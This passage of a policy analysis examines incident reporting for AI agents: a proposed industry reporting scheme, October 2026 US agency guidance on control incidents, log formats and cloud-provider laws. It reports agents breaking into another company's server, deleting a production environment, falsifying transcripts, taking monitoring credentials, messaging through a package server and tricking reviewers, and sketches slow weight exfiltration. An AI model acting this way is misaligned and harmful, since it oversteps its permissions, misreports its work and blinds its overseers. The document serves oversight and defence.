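The deadline for the confidential report depends on whether it is counted from the breach or from its discovery. In the Australian Medicare case, the report would have been due in June if counted from the breach, but could have been due as late as September if counted from OpenAI's discovery, whose date isn't public.

In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI both published faster than the draft would require. SAFE could have helped them identify the agents sooner, but only by matching reports from both companies. OpenAI could have reported the takeover of its package server as a near miss by 9 July, four business days after the alert. Hugging Face's report would have been due on 17 July. If that report had included the server's hostname, SAFE might have linked the takeover to Hugging Face's incident three days before the companies did.

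### What SAFE would mean for cloud providers

The draft invites cloud and tool providers to join, along with AI developers, companies that deploy models, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Neither Axios nor Cybersecurity Dive mentions a separate duty for cloud providers to monitor their customers, so cloud providers would apparently have the same duties as other members.

Those duties are fairly clear for a cloud provider's own agents, but they leave a gap. Under the three conditions that Axios lists, AWS might not have had to report the 13-hour outage its coding agent caused by deleting a production environment. The agent accessed nobody else's system and isn't known to have exposed any data.

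It is less clear what a provider should do about a customer's agent. If the agent breaks into a stranger's server from a rented machine, the provider may be the first to notice, but its contract with the customer may forbid it to share the customer's records. The provider could warn the customer and the victim, save the evidence it already holds and let the customer write the report. That would work if the customer were honest, but an attacker would ignore the warning, so SAFE would also need a rule for reports that a provider files on its own.

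Two of the three largest clouds belong to the alliance. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Amazon, which joined on the day the draft came out, and Microsoft, along with IBM, Cloudflare and the AI chip rental firm Crusoe. It doesn't list Google, Oracle, Alibaba, CoreWeave, which also rents out chips, or Modal, whose customer's open sandbox the agents used in July. The list is slightly out of date. GitLab announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) on 19 October that it had joined, but NVIDIA hadn't added it by 25 October.

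### Preserving the evidence

SAFE members would keep prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials from an incident. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned newsletter item, adds records of human interventions to this list.

In an interview with Axios, NVIDIA's Justin Boitano compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder, saying it captures everything the agent does. But a harness can miss what happens inside a script, and some of the July agents falsified their transcripts, which pilots can't do with a flight recorder. The cloud provider's audit log would be a useful second record.

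Storage costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle. At Uber's rate, 90 days of records would cover 18 million sessions. If each took up one megabyte, they would total 18 terabytes, which would cost a few hundred dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

The contents of the records are a bigger worry, since an archive of prompts and working passwords would be worth stealing. A company can cancel a leaked password and keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Two companies can then compare fingerprints to check whether they are investigating the same stolen password, without revealing it. Cloud providers can also offer storage that nobody can alter or delete for a fixed period. This would protect the records from an agent that had gained administrator rights, as the agents at OpenAI did.

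### The comparison with aviation

*Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) models SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA confidential accounts of things that went wrong. NASA removes the names and looks for patterns.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, who used to fly in California, describes filing such a report. He thought he had been cleared to enter restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could cause a collision another day.

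He reported it because NASA has no power to punish pilots and no commercial interest in the outcome. NASA protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. TinyFish writes that the system has received more than a million reports without exposing anyone's identity.

NASA's system relies on voluntary written accounts, and its immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US accidents and examines flight recorders. SAFE's backers blur the two. The Linux Foundation describes NASA's system as a response to flight accidents, and Boitano links it to flight recorders. SAFE would use the same channel for near misses and for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but companies have very different reasons to report them, because they often can't hide a break-in for long, while nobody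 outside may ever learn of a near miss.

Removing names from reports would also hide who filed them less well than it does in aviation. NASA receives reports from a huge number of pilots, but only a few companies could have run 1,200 hacking agents at once, so people in the industry could guess which one had filed that report.

SAFE has no equivalent of NASA yet. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and the Linux Foundation recommends neutral governance in which no company or part of the industry controls the findings. The alliance also has political aims, since NVIDIA used the launch announcement to argue against blanket restrictions on open models. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that the company was "trying to get in front of this conversation" about new laws (*Nvidia defends open source AI alliance*, 2026). A company that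 disagrees with NVIDIA about those laws may hesitate to report its worst failures to the alliance.

### Reporting without legal protection

The draft gives reporting companies no immunity. TinyFish quotes its wording, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could request the records a member had preserved for SAFE.

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's agent finds a leaked password and tries it on a supplier's system, which refuses it. If the retailer reports this, it creates a dated, written admission that its agent tried to break in. If the supplier suffers a real break-in the following year, its lawyers will want to see that admission. If the retailer reports nothing, its logs may expire after 90 days and the matter will probably end there.

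Serious incidents differ from near misses because American courts already expect companies to preserve relevant evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. The lack of protection is therefore likely to discourage near-miss reports the most, and Krell considers those the most valuable.

NVIDIA's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". The alliance expects companies to take part because security teams already share information about threats. That information is mostly about attacks on their own companies, though, while SAFE would have them report what their own agents did to others. Soriano's impression may also reflect who is in the alliance. Its many security companies have less to disclose than OpenAI and Anthropic, which haven't joined.

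### Developments since August

The Linux Foundation runs the alliance, which reduces NVIDIA's direct control. In October, Weatherford told Tech.eu that "hundreds and hundreds" of companies were waiting for the foundation to vet them. Asked whether the alliance was only symbolic, he said its success would depend on whether members were willing to collaborate, and acknowledged that some would ask whether sharing was good for their company.

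The draft itself has moved more slowly. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September. The alliance doesn't appear to have published a final version since then, and no company is known to have filed a report.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body of their own. The Information reported in September that its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. It could begin work by early 2027 and would turn the three companies' safety promises into testable standards. The report mentions no role for it in handling incidents. Without one, the laboratories whose agents caused the best-known break-ins would belong to a different organisation from the one holding the incident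 reports.

### Formats for the records

SAFE's members would struggle to compare even complete evidence if each company formatted its records differently. Existing open formats could solve much of this problem. OpenTelemetry covers what software does as it runs, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) covers security events, and STIX covers threats.

OpenTelemetry breaks a job into timed steps and links each step to the one that started it, so an investigator can follow an agent from a user's request through a model call to the resulting command. Its conventions for AI set common names for fields such as the agent and the tool. The project still labelled these conventions as under development in 2025, so the names could change. By default, they also leave out the text of prompts and answers to protect privacy, so a company using the defaults would lack some of the evidence that SAFE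 members are supposed to keep.

OCSF is closest to what cloud providers already record. AWS, Splunk and other companies launched it in 2022, released version 1.0 in 2023 and moved it to the Linux Foundation in 2024. It has standard layouts for events such as a login, a new network connection or a call to a cloud service, so a security team can search cloud and firewall records together without converting one into the other's format.

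STIX is for sharing conclusions after an investigation. If an agent has sent stolen files to an outside server, a STIX indicator can contain the server's address and the date from which the warning applies. Other companies can search their logs for the address without seeing the victim's data. The format would suit the machine-readable half of the proposed alert standard. OASIS, a standards body, approved version 2.1 in 2021, before companies used AI agents widely. That version has no object for an AI agent, and its object for incidents is only a stub, so sending a complete incident report under SAFE would require an agreed extension.

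### One agent action as a log record

In a made-up example, a parcel company runs a customer-service agent on a rented virtual machine and calls a model hosted by another company. A customer asks about a late parcel. While looking into it, the agent reads a file in the parcel company's cloud storage that contains every customer's address.

| Field | Example | Where it fits | Can the cloud provider fill it unaided? |
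|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 UTC | OCSF `time` | Yes |
| Customer account | The parcel company's account number | OCSF `cloud.account.uid` | Yes |
| Identity used | "support-tools" | OCSF `actor.user.name` | Yes |
| Source | Address of the rented machine | OCSF `src_endpoint.ip` | Yes |
| Operation | Read a file | OCSF `api.operation` | Yes |
| Target | The address file | OCSF `resources` | Yes |
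| Result | Success | OCSF `status` | Yes |
| Agent | "late-parcel agent" | OpenTelemetry `gen_ai.agent.name` | Only if the customer gives the agent its own identity |
| Model | Name and version | OpenTelemetry `gen_ai.request.model` | No, because another company serves it |
| Session | A number for the conversation | OpenTelemetry `gen_ai.conversation.id` | No |
| Tool | Shell | OpenTelemetry `gen_ai.tool.name` | No |
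| Command | Copy the address file to a working folder | OpenTelemetry `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No |
| Instruction | Find out why one parcel is late | OpenTelemetry `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
| Human approval | None | A field the company adds itself | No |

The provider can fill the first seven fields only if its log records reads of individual files. AWS's audit log omits these reads unless the customer turns on logging for them. Even then, those fields show only that an authorised identity read a file it had permission to read. The read becomes suspicious when compared with the agent's instruction, because an agent looking for one parcel doesn't need everybody's address. If the agent ran on the provider's own agent platform, with a model the provider served, the provider could fill most of the other fields too.

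To combine the two halves, an investigator needs something that appears in both. Matching by time works badly when many agents share an identity. If 100 agents use "support-tools" and each makes one call a second, every second has 100 candidates. A request ID would work much better. AWS, for example, returns an ID with each call to its services and writes the same ID in its audit log. If the harness saved that ID next to the tool call, the investigator could find the exact match.

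Two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, address the same problem, but neither is an approved standard. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), from May, would link a user's prompts and approvals to the resulting calls and tool use, even when these pass through several companies. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), from February, defines a signed record of an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning, into which companies could translate their existing logs. Investigators could use the signature to tell whether somebody had changed a record after the harness signed it, but not whether the agent had already fed the harness false output, so they would still need to check the record against the cloud provider's log.

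## The US government's October 2026 guidance on incidents caused by agents

Companies can compare their logs after an incident only if they kept them and know whom to contact. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on both points for organisations that train and test advanced agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. NSA collects foreign intelligence and helps protect sensitive government systems, and CISA works on civilian cyber defence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new name for AI. An executive order directs agencies to use it in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

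### What counts as a control incident

The agencies use the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures define the agent's task or keep people in charge of it, and they can be implicit. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The agencies' examples include break-ins and agents that make unauthorised payments, contact outsiders or operate physical equipment.

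This definition is broader in one respect than the SAFE draft's reporting conditions, which mostly concern other parties' systems and confidential information. The AWS coding agent's deletion of a production environment could count as a control incident if it went beyond the agent's intended task. OpenAI's agents probably met the definition by 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Responders found them that day using a package server as a message board.

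The agencies don't count an action as uninstructed if the operator or an adversary directed it. This excludes prompt injection and backdoored models, which somebody has intentionally altered to misbehave under certain conditions.

The agencies relate this to the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. The two call for different investigations. If an agent leaks files after reading instructions on a malicious web page, the defenders can block the page and look for the attacker. If it leaks files without such instructions, the operator has to examine how it trained and instructed the agent, and whether other copies are doing the same thing. A single event can be both kinds of incident. The Hugging Face break-in was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at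 Hugging Face.

But investigators often can't tell at first which kind of incident they have. In the ROME case, the published account doesn't rule out that the agent followed instructions hidden in a file it read. A cloud provider would see the same commands and connections either way, so it shouldn't wait for a classification before warning the customer. To tell which kind it was, the operator would need a record of what the agent read as well as what it did.

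A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The absence of harm doesn't make something a near miss. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the person maintaining it, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, but the agent had already exceeded its task. If a filter had blocked its messages, that would have been closer to a near miss. (The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the figures don't give a failure rate for ordinary products.)

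The word "significant" leaves a lot of room for judgement. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a shared scale, one laboratory may report an event that another treats as routine.

### The ten practices

| Phase | Practice | Examples of what the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Gives agents only the access they need; limits them to a list of approved network destinations |
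| Prepare | 2. Readiness of the organisation and staff | Runs drills; sets up a channel for outsiders to report incidents |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Watches the agent's reasoning, tool calls, machine and network traffic |
| Detect | 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Has people and AI systems try to evade them |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence | Saves logs, model versions and test environments |
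| Respond | 6. Stopping undesired activity | Shuts down the agents involved and cancels credentials they obtained |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Tests whether the repaired controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Warns the owners of systems that the agents exploited |
| Report | 9. Notifying the government | Meets legal duties, then shares further information voluntarily |
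| Report | 10. Informing the public | Publishes details where appropriate |

The agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that an agent can't leave tools or messages on a machine for the next agent to find. They also want operators to restrict communication between agents to intended channels. Both measures would have made the message board at OpenAI harder to set up and keep going.

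The recovery practice addresses another problem from that case. Agents were back on the internet a day after OpenAI resumed its evaluations. National Law Review gives the example of replaying the actions that led to an incident to see whether the strengthened controls catch them. Replaying them is a good test of a specific repair, but it can't show that agents won't find another route.

National Law Review reports that recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour behind the incident nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises an agent whenever it writes about breaking out of its sandbox, the agent may learn to stop writing about it but keep trying, and the developer would lose a useful warning sign.

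### Monitoring four layers and protecting the logs

Operators should first define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions, then monitor it at the model, harness, host and network layers. In a made-up example, an agent is doing a programming test on a machine that is supposed to be offline. It finds a password in a settings file and tries to upload its work to a public website.

| Layer | What the monitor could record |
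|---|---|
| Model | The agent writes that uploading its work would let it check the answer |
| Harness | The agent asks to run an upload script |
| Host | The script starts and opens the settings file |
| Network | The gateway refuses a connection to the website |

A simple rule at the network layer would catch this attempt, because the machine has no reason to contact any website. The model layer would help explain the attempt, and the host layer would show that a password may have leaked. If the machine were allowed to use the website, the network rule would not flag the attempt, and the operator would have to rely on the other layers.

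The agencies also suggest placing decoys they call "canaries" where an agent could reach them only by leaving its permitted area, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Agents can also attack the monitors. National Law Review says that operators should assume the text monitors read may contain attacks on the monitors. For example, an agent could add a comment to its code telling an AI reviewer that the security team has approved it. Operators should also keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, and have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering. If the run stops when a monitor fails, an agent can't gain time by disabling the monitor. But an ordinary software crash could then also halt an expensive training run, so operators may be tempted to make exceptions.

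The guidance calls for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let investigators reconstruct the agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning. An operator could send copies to storage that none of the agent's credentials can open. The sensors that supply the logs need the same protection, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for some of the company's monitoring sensors.

The evidence should include rejected actions and tool calls. These are easy to overlook because they had no effect, but several rejected attempts to reach the same server may show what an agent was trying to do before it found another way. The agencies also want the key facts verified by people and cross-checked by models from a different family, because a model related to the agent might miss the same things.

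Keeping all this creates legal difficulties, so National Law Review advises companies to reconcile it in advance with their deletion schedules and privacy obligations, including the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary.

### Whom to notify

The reporting phase covers several groups, who need different information. National Law Review's summary gives most of the details below.

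| Recipient | What the operator provides | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of compromised or exploited systems, including systems the agents only passed through | A notification | Voluntary under the guidance |
| Incident responders at those organisations | Timelines and transcripts | Voluntary under the guidance |
| Model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers | Lessons learned | Voluntary under the guidance |
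| CISA and law enforcement | Reports that existing law requires | Legal duty, where one applies |
| NIST's and NSA's super intelligence centres | Further details of control incidents and near misses | Voluntary |
| The public | Details of the incident, where appropriate | Voluntary, unless a law requires disclosure |

NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The October guidance asks for both. Its voluntary reports should focus on what the agents did without permission and why, because an ordinary breach report may describe only the damage to the computer system.

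The guidance includes systems that the agents only passed through, which is important for compute providers. In the Hugging Face case, these would include the sandbox rented by Modal's customer and the outside storage account. Once warned, the hosts of these systems could preserve logs even if they had noticed nothing themselves.

An operator may not know whom to warn, because its logs may contain an internet address without the name of the company using it. The cloud provider that controls the address can usually identify its customer and forward the warning. An outsider affected by an agent may not know which operator to contact. The agencies want operators to have a channel for receiving reports, but Hugging Face couldn't have used OpenAI's until it knew the agents were OpenAI's.

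The guidance is also looser about timing than the SAFE draft, at least for public disclosure. SAFE proposes a preliminary public report within 30 days when appropriate, while The Vanguard USA says the agencies want operators to share details "as early as feasible".

### The role of compute and cloud providers

The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The named audience does not include companies that only rent out the machines these agents run on.

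National Law Review's summary of the ten practices mentions infrastructure providers once, as part of the "value chain" with which operators should share lessons. It lists no separate duty for them to monitor customers, check identities, keep logs or report incidents. A cloud owner that also trains agents, such as Google, is in the guidance's main audience because it trains them.

Operators would still depend on compute providers for some of the practices. Customers who rent bare machines can run their own host monitoring, but they may need the provider to supply network logs and a quick way to isolate a machine. On a managed agent platform, the provider may control all four layers, so the customer can follow the guidance only if the provider makes the records available.

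The agencies also tell operators to pay particular attention to ways of copying a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. A cloud provider might notice such a copy much more easily than an agent's usual text traffic. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which would take about two hours and 13 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. An agent that spread the transfer over 30 days to avoid attention would still send about 33 gigabytes a day, compared with the roughly 20 megabytes of text a very active agent sends daily.

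Cloud customers often move that much data for legitimate reasons, so alerts based on size alone would produce many false alarms. The operator could prevent many of these by telling the provider which machines hold model weights and where those machines are allowed to send data. The provider could then flag any large transfer from those machines to another destination.

### What the May workshop found

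The guidance builds on a workshop that NIST held on 14 May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presents it as part of the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups took part. NIST published its workshop report on 2 November, about two weeks after the guidance, and announced it in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

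Besides asking for reasoning-layer telemetry, participants warned that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents harder to investigate. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, an investigator who repeats the task 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), and would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Rerunning the agent is therefore a poor substitute for logs of the original incident.

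ExecutiveGov reports that participants discussed "authorization-scoped" containment measures, in which responders would cut off the agent's access to everything it has permission to use, not just one machine. They can do that quickly only if they already have a list of those permissions.

NIST (2026) lists Robert Saul, who runs the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, among the speakers. His slides (Saul, 2026) recommend making an inventory of "non-human identities", such as service accounts and the keys that programs use to log in. He also suggests mapping the flow of data, recording how the system can fail, and deciding beforehand what responders can isolate without stopping the business. This is sensible advice on how organisations using AI can prepare, but it doesn't commit AWS to warning anyone about a customer's agent.

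Contracts could create such commitments. The workshop identified a need for stronger terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, and ExecutiveGov's list of vendors includes cloud providers, model providers and resellers. For example, a contract could require a host to tell its customer within an hour if a rented machine appears to be attacking another company, and to save a copy of the machine before deleting it.

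Such a term would work best when the customer is honest. It could also authorise the host to contact the victim, who has no contract with either company and so no contractual right to a warning. If a customer rents machines to carry out attacks, the host would need permission to alert the authorities without telling the customer first.

NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. The second part could cover control incidents outside training and testing. NIST also plans to work on logging and evidence, and might update its log-management guide as a result.

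### Does the guidance overlook the victims?

Mitiga's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the guidance serves AI laboratories and leaves their potential victims exposed. The guidance is mainly for organizations that are training or evaluating agents, and none of the victims he lists was doing either when the incident reached it. His company sells detection products, but readers can check his objection against the guidance.

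The guidance's stated scope reasonably answers part of this criticism. The agencies wrote it for the organisations that run the agents, and preventing a break-in at the source can protect companies that have never heard of the guidance. It also helps victims indirectly through notifications, shared transcripts and inbound reporting channels. The guidance excludes prompt injection, but the existing rules for cybersecurity incidents can cover those attacks.

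NSA weakened this answer in its press release of 20 October, which describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). A hijacked agent acts outside its user's intent, so readers could reasonably think that the term includes prompt injection. The guidance itself excludes prompt injection, and doesn't require a control incident to have any effect outside the company. In the same release, NSA strongly encourages all organisations using SI to adopt the guidance's practices.

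The co-founder's more specific objection is that the four monitored layers don't include identity, by which he means records of the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to access other services. For example, an agent may have a token that lets it read an employee's email. When it uses the token, the email service records the access in a log the agent can't write to.

These records matter most to a company whose agent runs on somebody else's platform. The vendor has the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the company has the logs of its own email, storage and cloud accounts. The co-founder recommends giving each agent a separate, short-lived credential, learning its normal pattern of access, and raising an alert when the agent departs from it. A cloud provider's audit logs could supply much of the data needed for this.

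The guidance does address identity in places. Its preparation advice includes limiting access and managing credentials, its response phase includes cancelling credentials the agent obtained, and it refers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. But the objection holds for monitoring. An agent that uses a valid token to read the wrong mailbox may produce an ordinary-looking network connection, while the email service's access log would show which mailbox it opened. Adding identity as a fifth layer would be a small change and would make the guidance more useful to companies that deploy agents.

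US and allied cyber agencies had already issued guidance on AI agents in May 2026.

Although the October practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed an agent with reasonable care. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A laboratory that wants to meet that benchmark might require its cloud provider to keep certain logs or report suspicious activity, even though the agencies haven't asked the provider to do either.

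## Incident-reporting and information-sharing laws that bind cloud providers

The October guidance is voluntary and sets no separate duties for companies that only rent out machines. Several binding laws cover cloud providers, but most require a provider to report damage to its own service. When a customer's agent attacks someone else, the provider's service usually keeps working.

In a hypothetical case, a logistics company in Rotterdam rents a machine in Ireland from an American cloud provider and runs a coding agent on it. The agent tries thousands of passwords on the servers of a payments company in Jakarta, gets in and downloads 40 gigabytes. Nobody at the logistics company asked for this or has noticed it. The cloud provider's network logs show the login attempts and the download.

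### The EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical sectors, covers cloud and data-centre providers. Under Article 23, a provider that becomes aware of a significant incident must send the national authority or its incident-response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

The incident must have a significant impact on the provider's own services. A 2024 EU regulation sets thresholds, such as a cloud service being completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes or a direct loss of more than €500,000. A 13-hour outage like the one AWS's coding agent caused would qualify if it took down a whole cloud service in the EU, because the outage threshold applies regardless of cause. The attack on the Jakarta company probably wouldn't qualify, because it caused no loss to the provider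 or its other customers. The provider could still report it voluntarily under Article 30, which also covers near misses.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to inform the police promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This requirement might cover an agent shutting down a hospital's systems, but it would not cover one stealing payment records.

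### CIRCIA in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will create the first US reporting duty that applies across all critical sectors. The duty isn't in force yet. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still going on as of 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and the rule's final terms remain unknown.

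Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). These would almost certainly include the large cloud providers, because information technology is one of the 16 covered sectors.

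But the duty applies when a company itself "experiences" an incident, as National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains, and in the example the company in Jakarta experienced the break-in. If the agent had instead escaped from its rented machine into the provider's management systems, the provider would have had to report the escape. One of the proposal's tests is a significant compromise of a third party, but this is meant for a customer harmed by a breach at its supplier, the reverse of the example.

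### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

British rules from 2018 already cover cloud services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add many managed service providers and data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. A server with eight H100 chips draws about ten kilowatts, so a one-megawatt site could hold roughly 800 of these chips. The Bill would therefore cover the sites that many specialist AI clouds use. It would also apply to foreign operators that deliver the service in the UK, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

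A UK bill would require companies to flag an incident within 24 hours and send a full report within three days, according to TRT World's *New law seeks to forge Britain’s digital shield* (2025). It would also expand duties to notify customers. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and that the Bill was still going through Parliament.

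The ordinary reporting duty has the same gap as NIS2, but a late amendment may narrow it. On 12 October, the government announced that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, and that its cyber and AI security bodies were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). A week later, the government tabled a clause on AI incidents, which Miller's *Cyber security* describes as a power to gather information when the "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident.

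Miller objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. The logistics company in the example wasn't watching its agent at all, so it is unclear whether the clause would apply. When an MP asked what sort of event the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her with an answer. Miller also points out that near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. His company, HelmGuard, caught one of its own agents trying to fetch secrets from a live system, but its defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report.

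Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes the opposite criticism, warning that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause's reach will depend on secondary legislation, which the government plans to write after consulting industry.

### Laws that bind only AI developers

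Three other laws deal with AI incidents directly, but they put the duty on the company that developed the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have duties under these laws as developers, but a company that only rents out computing power has none.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice for these companies adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might well count. In the example, the model's maker might have to report the attack if it learned of it, but the cloud provider has no duty to tell the maker.

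California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which none of the laboratories' break-ins in 2026 is known to have done. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI therefore come closer to qualifying than the break-ins do. The state must also accept reports from the public, so a cloud provider's staff could submit one.

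New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers similar events and gives large developers 72 hours.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom, and how fast | Must the cloud provider in the example report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Cloud providers and other critical services | Incidents with a significant impact on their own services | National authority or response team: 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Probably not |
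| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | About 316,000 organisations under the proposal | Substantial incidents they experience; ransom payments | CISA: 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Probably not |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK, not yet law) | Cloud, managed service and data-centre providers, among others | Incidents affecting their own systems | Regulator and the national cyber centre: 24 hours, then 72 hours | Probably not; the AI clause might let ministers ask for information |
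| AI Act (EU) | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office: without undue delay | No |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State emergency office: 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if lives are at risk | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | State office: 72 hours | No |

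A small change in wording could close much of the gap by requiring a provider to report when it has good reason to believe that a customer's machine is breaking into someone else's system. A duty limited to what the provider already knows wouldn't force it to search its customers' data. But it would give a careless provider a reason to monitor less, so the law might also need to set a minimum standard for network monitoring.

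### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The provider in the example may want to warn the Jakarta company even if no law requires it to. The main US law protecting such warnings is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA, like the agency). It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government. Companies that follow its rules can't be sued for sharing this information, and competitors such as Amazon and Google can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law.

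*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) lists other protections. Sharing information doesn't waive the confidentiality of a company's legal advice, the government must treat commercial information as confidential, and the Act overrides conflicting state laws. The Act also applies "notwithstanding" other federal laws, which is important for cloud providers because of the privacy rules described below.

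A break-in by an agent acting without instructions would probably count as a threat under the Act. The Act defines a threat by what an action may do to a computer system, so no one has to show that a person intended it. The agent's source address, the times of its attempts and its method of guessing passwords would be reasonable indicators. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police would be much harder to fit under this definition, since it didn't threaten a computer.

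The Act has three limits that affect agent incidents. First, it protects a company for sharing information but not for the underlying conduct, so a company whose agent caused damage can still be sued over it. Second, it lets a company monitor its own systems but requires written consent to monitor someone else's, and a rented virtual machine could arguably be either. Providers can settle this in the contract. Third, it does not protect sharing with foreign governments. A provider could warn a private company in Jakarta under the Act's protection, but if the agent had attacked Indonesia's tax authority, the provider would be safer sending the warning through the US government.

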